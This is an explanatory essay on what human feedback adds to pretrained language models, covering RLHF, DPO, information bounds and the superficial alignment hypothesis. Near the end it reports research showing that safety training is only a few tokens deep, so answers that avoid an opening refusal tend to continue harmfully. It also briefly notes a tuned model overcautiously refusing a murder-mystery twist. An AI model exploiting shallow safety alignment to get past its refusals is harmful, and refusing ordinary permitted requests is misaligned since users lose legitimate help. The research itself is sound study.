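# What human feedback adds beyond what a language model learned in pretraining

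## What would it mean for human feedback to add information?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing, including books, news articles, computer code and web forums. Their developers then adjust them with the help of people, who write example answers for the models to imitate or choose between answers the models have produced. These demonstrations, ratings and comparisons are usually called "human feedback".

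Pretraining text contains an enormous amount of human opinion, including advice columns, product reviews and arguments about manners. A model that predicts such text well has learned a good deal about what people like, so it isn't obvious how much a paid labeler adds by clicking on the better of two answers. The click might provide information the model could not have worked out, or it might repeat what the model would have predicted.

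### From predicting text to following instructions

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Good prediction takes knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and then starts a worked solution. A model needs some version of long multiplication to continue the solution correctly.

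A model with only this training is a base model. It continues documents, and it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, also names Bush in response to the same words, but it adds only his dates in office and stops after two sentences.

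Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and it traditionally starts with demonstrations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, an adjusted version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. The model then learned to predict these responses token by token, as in pretraining.

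Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for qualities like tone or tact there may be no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers. So for a second dataset, of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. Each pair of responses in a ranking gives a preference label, which is a record that a judge preferred one response to the other.

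No set of labels can cover every answer a model might give. The next step is therefore a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the labels and can then score any response. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

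Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of about 2.2 means 90%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the policy for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations, because a policy that moves further away can exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

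No person judges the outputs in this last step, which Ouyang and colleagues ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Anything the policy learns there about what people want comes from the reward model, which learned it from the earlier labels and from pretraining.

The effect was large. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when a block of text was added before each of GPT-3's prompts to get it to follow instructions, so a prompt could do part of what the feedback did. But the choice of that text also depended on the labelers. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, then picked the one that scored highest on the reward model, which was trained on the labelers' rankings.

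Current recipes have more stages than this. According to Lambert, the main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. This is post-training but not human feedback, and people often fail to distinguish the two when they argue about what post-training does.

### Counting a judgment in bits

Information theory gives an exact measure of how much a judgment adds. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an answer that had probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so less likely answers carry more information. Entropy is the average of this information over all the possible answers, so it measures how uncertain the answer was beforehand.

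Suppose a pretrained model gets a prompt and two responses, and predicts with 90% confidence that a person will prefer the first. Nine times in ten the person does, and the answer carries 0.15 bits. One time in ten the person picks the other response, and the answer carries 3.32 bits. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

When the model is 50% confident, the answer carries one bit of information. This falls slowly at first, to 0.81 bits at 75% confidence, and reaches 0.08 bits at 99%.

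*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to picture these numbers. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of prompts, but only Alice has the labels. To send Bob each label, she needs −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that label. She sends very little if the model predicts well, but if it is overconfident, she can send more than she would with no model. With 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, the average is 1.42 bits per label. The 0.47 in the example assumes that the model's 90% predictions are right 90% of the time.

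By this measure, comparisons carry little information. Ignoring ties, there are 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, so a ranking can carry at most about 18.5 bits, no matter how many pairs it is split into. Even if all 33,000 InstructGPT rankings had been that long and completely unpredictable, they would fit in less than 80 kilobytes.

But the entropy of the label isn't quite the right quantity, because a label can be unpredictable for bad reasons. Write *B* for the behaviour that people want, *L* for the label, *M* for the pretrained model, and *X* for the prompt with its candidate responses. What a human judgment reveals about the desired behaviour, once the model and the prompt are known, is the conditional mutual information:

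$$I(B; L \mid M, X) = H(L \mid M, X) - H(L \mid B, M, X)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label given the model and the prompt, which was 0.47 bits in the example. The second is the noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if we also knew exactly what behaviour people want. The difference is the non-redundant information in the label.

Suppose a labeler clicks on the wrong response one time in ten. If the model gives each response a 50% chance of being the one people want, the label has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.47 bits are noise and 0.53 bits are information about the desired behaviour. In the earlier example, the model predicted the label with 90% confidence. If the remaining 10% comes only from possible misclicks, all 0.47 bits of the label's entropy are noise, and the label adds no information about the desired behaviour.

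Real labels are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, reports that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, and that labelers often disagreed even when they understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and every disagreement came from a mistake, each contractor would be right roughly 84% of the time. For a pair where either answer was equally likely beforehand, a label would then carry about 0.36 bits of information and 0.64 bits of noise.

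Some labels may not reflect any preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people asked to rate a routine greeting will produce a number whether or not they have a view about it. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In the extreme case of purely random labels, Donoway and colleagues show that Alice has to send every label in full and Bob's model gets no better at predicting new ones.

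### What a model can lack

A model can lack a fact or a skill. If its pretraining text ends before an election, that text doesn't include the result. Marks and colleagues cite chess as an example of a missing skill, because small pretrained models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn the skill from scratch.

A model can also have a skill without any indication that people want it used. A base model has seen both good and bad computer code and can write either. It often writes the worse kind because, as Marks and colleagues put it, high-quality code is not always the most probable continuation. The model lacks information about which kind to produce, rather than the skill to write good code.

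Suppose a model can write both formal and casual English, and you ask it for a note telling Sam that you can't come on Friday. It could write "I regret that I shall be unable to attend" or "can't do friday, sorry!!", and the request doesn't indicate which you want. If both are equally likely to be right, a person who picks the casual note supplies one bit of information. That bit doesn't improve the model's English, but without it the model would produce the wrong note half the time, however well it wrote.

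How much the label adds depends on the prompt. If the prompt says "my manager Sam" instead of "Sam", the model can predict the formal note with some confidence, so the label adds much less. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar example of a consistent person who writes formally at work and casually with friends, and whose behaviour is predictable from the person and the situation together.

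A single example can be enough to settle such a choice. Donoway and colleagues consider a learner with *m* equally likely candidate rules, who then sees an example that fits only one of them. The learner's uncertainty falls from log₂ *m* bits to zero. They illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of answer the questioner wants. This works best with demonstrations. A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average, so a single label cannot routinely settle a choice among many rules. A label that rules out 1,023 of 1,024 candidates must be one that the learner had given a probability of about one in a thousand.

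Feedback can also add knowledge of a particular person or group. Perhaps everyone in Sam's office, managers included, writes in lower case. The formal note was a sensible guess about managers in general, but it is wrong here, and only somebody who knows the office can correct it. The word "helpful" raises the same problem on a larger scale. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation. One begins by saying that it sounds really stressful, and the other, which plenty of people would want, tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it.

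The rough calculation above treated every disagreement between labelers as a slip, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises research in which disagreement can also come from ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values. Disagreement that looks like noise when the target is what people want in general can be information about what a particular person wants. The InstructGPT labelers also had to guess what customers meant by their prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Much of what the reward models learned did carry over within that group. They predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. But all of these contractors had passed the same screening test, so the small drop is weak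 evidence of how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

A single label rarely shows which gap it has filled. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa, "as of my last update", and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer. This label could supply a new fact to a model whose pretraining ended while Zuma was in office. If the model already knew about Ramaphosa, the label might at most suggest that people like careful answers, or that this person does, or only that they dislike wrong ones.

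### Does feedback teach or select?

People who work on these systems tend to hold one of two intuitions. One is that feedback selects from what the model already learned in pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) offered this as a way to think about InstructGPT: the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It based this on scale, since the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds support by looking at directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. It finds that directions taken from early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant. Post-training seems to reuse these traits instead of building them, though somebody still has to decide how much of each trait the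 assistant should show.

The other intuition is that feedback teaches. Lambert thinks the selection view fits only light post-training, and he rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment training teaches little beyond format and style. He points to base models that learned to write out long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems, and then scored higher on a range of reasoning tests. This is a serious argument about post-training but a weaker one about human feedback, because a program can check the answers to mathematics problems. It doesn't establish whether a person's preference between two essays can build an ability in the same way. Marks and colleagues, who lean towards selection, say it is very poorly understood how far post-training is "just elicitation", meaning getting a model to use what it already has.

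The gap between the two cases is measurable. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often elicit a large part of its maximum performance, while teaching a model an ability it lacks to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. Selecting among existing behaviors still takes some information, though. A model needs about ten bits to select the right behavior from a thousand, and unless it can predict those bits from what it has read, they have to come from somewhere else.

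## How can feedback change a model by selecting among behaviours it already has?

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF has an exact mathematical solution. If training reached that solution, the trained model could produce exactly the same set of answers as the starting model, but it would give high-reward answers more often and low-reward answers less often.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

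Take a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives response y, r(y) for the reward of that response, and π for the new policy. Training looks for the π that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, and β is a number the developers choose, which sets the price of moving away. The solution is

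$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the solution gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into J makes π₀ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is largest when π equals π\*.

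Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, and people want answer C, which it almost never gives.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | New probability, β = 0.2 | New probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 0.784 | 0.039 |
| B | 0.099 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 0.129 | 0.957 |

With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies C's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and C goes from 0.1% to 96% of answers. A and B have the same reward, so A stays about nine times as likely as B.

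The KL divergence between the old and new policies is 9.3 bits when β is 0.1, but only 0.7 bits when β is 0.2. The feedback is the same in both cases, since someone chose the best of three answers, which takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits on average to record. So the distance a policy has moved is a poor measure of how much information the feedback provided.

The 9.3 bits mostly reflect how rarely the starting model wrote C, which is separate from how well it could predict that people want C. A base model that usually writes mediocre code may still be able to predict which of two programs a reviewer would prefer. If the starting model could have predicted the verdict on C with near certainty, the label added almost no new information, even though the policy moved 9.3 bits.

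If C had started with a probability of exactly zero, it would have stayed at zero for any finite reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of zero, so in principle a large enough reward can make almost any text likely. With β = 0.1, an answer that starts at one in a trillion needs a reward of about 2.8 to become as likely as all the zero-reward alternatives combined.

### Reward as evidence

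Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule takes the probability of each possibility before the evidence came in (the prior), multiplies it by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to 1 (the posterior). Here the starting model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the fit to the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior.

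In their example, the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then e^r is that probability, and the best policy is the starting model's distribution of texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Its texts cover the same subjects in the same styles as the starting model's, except where those are associated with offensiveness.

On this reading, 1/β is the number of times each piece of evidence is counted, because e^(r/β) is e^r raised to the power 1/β. With β set to 0.1, one verdict in the table moves the policy as far as ten independent verdicts of that strength would justify. That can be sensible if the developers trust the verdict, but the extra confidence comes from them, not from the labelers.

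The penalty preserves the starting model's variety. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, so it would write the same poem every time it was asked for one. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly.

Real training runs follow this picture only loosely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

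### Selecting without training

A developer can also select answers without changing the model at all. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a limit on how far this moves the distribution of answers:

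$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 the limit is about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits (nats are the same measure with natural logarithms).

The formula follows from giving each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's responses that score lower. Ordinary samples have ranks spread evenly over this range. The rank of the best of n samples has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is highest near 1. The average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density is ln n − (n−1)/n.

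This calculation assumes that the model almost never writes the same response twice. Researchers had commonly treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it can be very inaccurate. Suppose a model has only two answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time. Best-of-16 almost always returns the good one, but the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is much more accurate for long responses. If no response has a probability above one in a million, their results imply an error below 0.0005 nats for n = 16.

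Best-of-n needs many samples when the wanted answer is rare. Sixteen samples from the model in the table would include C only 1.6% of the time. Getting C 96% of the time, the rate the formula gives for β = 0.1, would take about 3,100 samples per question.

Training can build this kind of selection into the model, so that it doesn't have to generate extra samples later. According to *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), under certain assumptions, one response from a trained policy can earn nearly as much reward on average as the best of K responses from the initial policy.

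### A ceiling on what the labels can add

Suppose people supply N yes-or-no labels. However the developers process them, the final policy cannot contain more than N bits of information about what people want beyond what was in the pretrained model and the prompts. In the earlier notation, with L now standing for all N labels and Z for the final policy,

$$I(B; Z \mid M, X) \;\le\; I(B; L \mid M, X) \;\le\; N \text{ bits}$$

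The first step is the data-processing inequality, which holds that no computation on data can create information about where the data came from. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) proves this for training pipelines. The training algorithm builds the policy Z from the model, the prompts, the labels and some random numbers. Anyone who already has the model, the prompts and the labels therefore learns nothing more about B from Z, so Z can't contain more information about B than the labels do. Noise in the labels lowers this limit further.

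Sampling from the model adds no new information about people, because the samples are made only from the model and random numbers. Li and colleagues describe a process in which sampling provides variety and an outside signal selects from it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning. The policy may produce thousands of tokens for each prompt, but the useful information is entirely in the rewards, and k yes-or-no rewards per prompt carry at most k bits.

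Scores can give the model new information when a program checks its answers to mathematics problems, but scores from a reward model, as in InstructGPT's last step, give it no new information about people.

Li and colleagues repeatedly trained an AI judge on its own earlier verdicts, with no external criteria. Its acceptance rate fell with each round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the responses it was judging stayed the same.

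The ceiling applies to information about what people want, and a model's test scores can rise without any such information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) assigned rewards by coin flip and proved that these rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. They then trained saved versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on made-up arithmetic problems. One version from the second stage of OLMo-2's training started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs, but four of those runs produced most of the gain. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

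In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. Picking the best of 32 runs by accuracy itself draws on up to five bits of information about correct answers, so the 68.5% overstates how well the method works. Still, the contrast suggests that the instruction was enough to bring out a way of working that the model already had, and that chance rewards sometimes reinforced it.

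### Why reinforcement learning still helps

RLHF looks wasteful under the data-processing inequality, because the labels first pass through a reward model, which can lose information, and the policy is then trained on its own samples, which add none. Training the policy directly on the labels would be simpler. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward. The reward then equals β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward, and the constant cancels when two responses are compared.

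Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if optimization is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. They tested this by training models to summarize Reddit posts. Both routes began from the same model and used the same human comparisons, optimizer and settings. In the offline version, DPO trained the policy directly on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries.

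Online training beat offline training by about 10 to 12 points in win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained offline, with no new human data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, report that online methods strongly outperform offline ones on both mathematics and instruction following. *Aletheia* (2026) finds that, for models that check computer code, online training's lead shrinks from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion.

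Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the result. Extra training steps can't account for it, because both versions took the same number. Nearly tripling the set of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that additional samples make the optimization easier even if they contain no new information. The best-supported explanation was that judging an answer can be easier to learn than producing one.

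They illustrate the difference with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. If the rule behind people's preferences is simple, a reward model may be able to learn it from a modest number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then computes a policy from that rule, and it only has to consider policies that are best for some simple rule. Offline training has to search among all policies, including many that fit the labels by accident.

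*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites theoretical results in which a learned judge's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, while the error of a model that imitates varied experts shrinks only as 1/√n. With a hundred times as much data, the judge's error falls by a factor of 100 and the imitating model's by a factor of 10.

If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which makes generation much simpler, and online training then added about one point at most. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in one human-written reference summary, and online training then added nothing. A judge would need to know the reference summary to apply this score, and anyone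 who knows it can copy it.

The ROUGE-L result is weaker support than it looks, because a reward model without access to the reference summaries may just rank summaries poorly, which would also produce no improvement. The evidence from model size is more direct, because a reward model much smaller than the policy selected the better outputs about as well as one of the same size. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

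Judging can still be difficult even though it is easier to learn. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 32-billion-parameter model as a judge improved its accuracy by 10%. The same training barely helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model judge its own answers, and using the smaller model as the reward model did not improve the policy.

None of this breaks the data-processing inequality, which ignores how much computation is needed to extract information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess without any human games. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best moves, so the trained network contains almost no new information in Shannon's sense. But nobody can tell what the best moves are just by reading the rules, and AlphaZero had to compute them. Reinforcement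 learning on a reward model can likewise compute what a set of labels implies. No amount of computation would reveal that everyone in Sam's office writes in lower case if neither the labels nor the pretraining text gave any sign of it.

### Where the picture is idealized

In practice, training can only reward answers that the policy has written, although the formula for the best policy assumes that training can adjust every possible answer. With 25 samples, the model in the table has about a 2.5% chance of producing C at least once. If C never appears, its reward has no direct effect, however high. Training may still make a rare answer likely enough to appear, in stages, if it first makes the answer's opening steps more common. Experiments on new abilities test how far this can go.

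The formula also assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers to all prompts, so making C more likely changes other probabilities too. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Training then searches for the closest policy it can find, and A and B may not keep their nine-to-one ratio.

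Shared parameters also let a few labels change a model's behaviour across many requests. Suppose a model writes half its notes formally and half casually, and a single bit of feedback establishes that people want casual ones. If the model applies this everywhere, its policy moves by one bit on every request for a note, so one bit of feedback produces a million bits of movement over a million requests. Lambert reports that RLHF generalizes across domains far better than training on demonstrations does, and suggests that one reason is that RLHF compares whole responses instead of teaching specific tokens.

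But the formula takes the reward of every answer as given, so a person or another system has to determine how far a label extends. A reward model has to estimate most of these rewards from comparisons on other prompts, and small mistakes can have large effects. Suppose it wrongly gives B a reward of 1 as well. With β = 0.1, B's probability would rise to 99% and C's would be only 1%, because B was already 99 times as likely as C before training.

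## Does alignment training teach only style and format?

The best-known form of the selection view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". *LIMA* also infers that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model, which is easier to test than the hypothesis itself.

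Even if alignment training teaches only style and format, people still have to show the model which style and format they want. The dispute is about whether their examples also teach the model abilities or facts it lacked.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with good responses. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit and 50 tasks from an existing research collection, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. They used no preference labels or reinforcement learning.

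Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% of the time, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Giving a 7-billion-parameter model up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not improve its answers, but filtering the examples for quality did. LIMA was trained only on single exchanges, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns in test chats. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues to the training set, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach conversation from scratch, although the test covered only ten chats.

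These models are all long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But people still often infer that learning was shallow because the dataset was small, and whether a dataset is small depends on how it is measured. LIMA's 1,000 responses contain about 685,000 tokens. If the base model needed just one bit per token to predict them, they would contain about 86 kilobytes of information, slightly more than the upper limit for all 33,000 of InstructGPT's rankings. Most of that information is about topics such as how to cook an omelette rather than what people want from an assistant. Even so, 1,000 demonstrations don't obviously contain less information than tens of thousands of rankings.

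The examples also drew on more human judgment than you might expect from their number. Zhou and colleagues kept only Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, so the site's users had already cast at least 4,000 upvotes for those 400 answers.

### What a preference test can miss

The 43% combines wins with ties, so the raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. As the judge, GPT-4 chose LIMA's answer over its own 19% of the time.

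A bigger problem is that a judge may pick the better-looking answer without checking whether it is right. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

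People who worked through the sums might have judged better than GPT-4o. But in the original study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as the workers agreed with each other (82%). Because a test like this mostly measures surface features, it can make alignment look superficial.

Comparing average answers also hides rare failures. A model that gave a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred would lose about three of the 300 comparisons as a result. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of declining a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The results were worse in a later test by Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), described in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They trained Llama 2 7B on the LIMA examples and gave it 100 harmful requests.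 Its answers received the worst possible harm rating 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the base model, probably because the examples had made it better at following instructions.

Whether 80% is good enough depends on what the corollary means by tuning a model "sufficiently". An online critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, points out that LIMA doesn't define the word. It also argues that a small set of good answers can't show whether their writer is helpful or only behaves well until something triggers a change.

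The superficial alignment hypothesis is a claim about where a model's abilities come from, and it does not predict that bad answers will disappear. For the same reason, an average score on 300 prompts is weak evidence for it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to the lack of a precise definition, and proposes one based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

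### Where base and tuned models disagree

A more direct test compares a model's predictions before and after alignment training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

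The tokens outside the base model's top three were mostly words like "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot", which set the tone or structure of an answer. For a question about dog breeds, the base model already ranked the key answer, "Chihuahua", first. The base and aligned models disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

This test made answering much easier for the base model, because it only had to continue text that the tuned model had written. Lin and colleagues found that base Llama 2 could answer fluently after the words "Thank you for asking! The". Without an opening like this, a base model often repeats the question or makes up more questions.

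The ranking also doesn't measure how much probability each model gives a token. "Chihuahua" can rank first in both models even if the base model gives it a 30% chance and the tuned model gives it 99%. A user who samples answers from the two models would notice the difference.

Even 7.8% of tokens is a fair amount of text. The tuned Llama 2 7B wrote about 250 words per answer, so a typical answer had about 20 tokens that the base model ranked fourth or lower. The base model can give such a token a probability of at most one in four, so each carries at least two bits, for a total of at least 40 bits per answer. But this total measures how far tuning moved the model from the base model, which is a poor guide to how much information people had to give it.

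*Nudging* (2024) adds that base and tuned models differ mostly where the base model is uncertain about the next token. It also finds that inserting a few of the tuned model's tokens at those points makes the base model behave more like the tuned one. This makes sense if many continuations are reasonable and training determines which one the model uses.

Lin and colleagues then asked how far a prompt could go with no training at all. Their prompt, URIAL, has general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The averages were:

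| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

So a thousand tokens of text did about as well as alignment training, at least by these judges' standards. Lin and colleagues caution that mathematics, coding and acting as an agent may still need training.

But like the text added to GPT-3's prompts in the InstructGPT study, this prompt also draws on human feedback. An ordinary prompt with plain example answers scored only 3.18 on Llama 2 7B, so much of URIAL's advantage probably came from how the researchers styled their example answers. They copied features of ChatGPT's answers, such as numbered lists, and they attribute ChatGPT's frequent use of lists to the large amount of human feedback used to train it. They also based their general instructions on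 those supplied with Llama 2's tuned version. The prompt therefore still relied on information from people, some of whom had provided it for a different model.

### Safety in the first few words

Refusals are an extreme case of alignment training changing the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to base models with no safety training. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%, slightly below the 2.1% for the model's safety-trained version.

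The base models had presumably learned from pretraining that people who begin by refusing don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore work by making an opening refusal likely and changing little else. Qi and colleagues found that the KL divergence between tuned and base models on a set of harmful answers was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model itself produces. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal therefore gets almost no feedback on how to continue an answer that began harmfully. Its safety then depends on the opening words, and a response that doesn't open with a refusal tends to continue much as the base model's would.

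Safety training has to teach a model which requests to refuse, as well as a stock apology. The researchers added the apology to requests they already knew were harmful. A model that began every answer with it would be safe but useless. Counting changed tokens doesn't measure the decision about when to refuse, which is also easy to get wrong. Lin and colleagues found that the tuned Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

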